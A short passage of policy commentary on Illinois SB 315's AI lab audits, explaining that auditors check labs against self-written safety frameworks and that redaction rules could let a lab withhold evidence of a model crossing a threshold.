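None of these audits would produce a halt finding. An Illinois auditor checks whether a lab has complied with the act, which includes following a safety framework that the lab wrote, with thresholds it chose. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, and it is a real improvement on trusting a lab's word that it follows its own rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the lab may restrict note-taking and require her to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the lab must publish it and send it to the state, but it may first redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety. If the evidence that a model had crossed a threshold were also a trade secret, the lab could omit it from the copy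 it sent to the attorney general.
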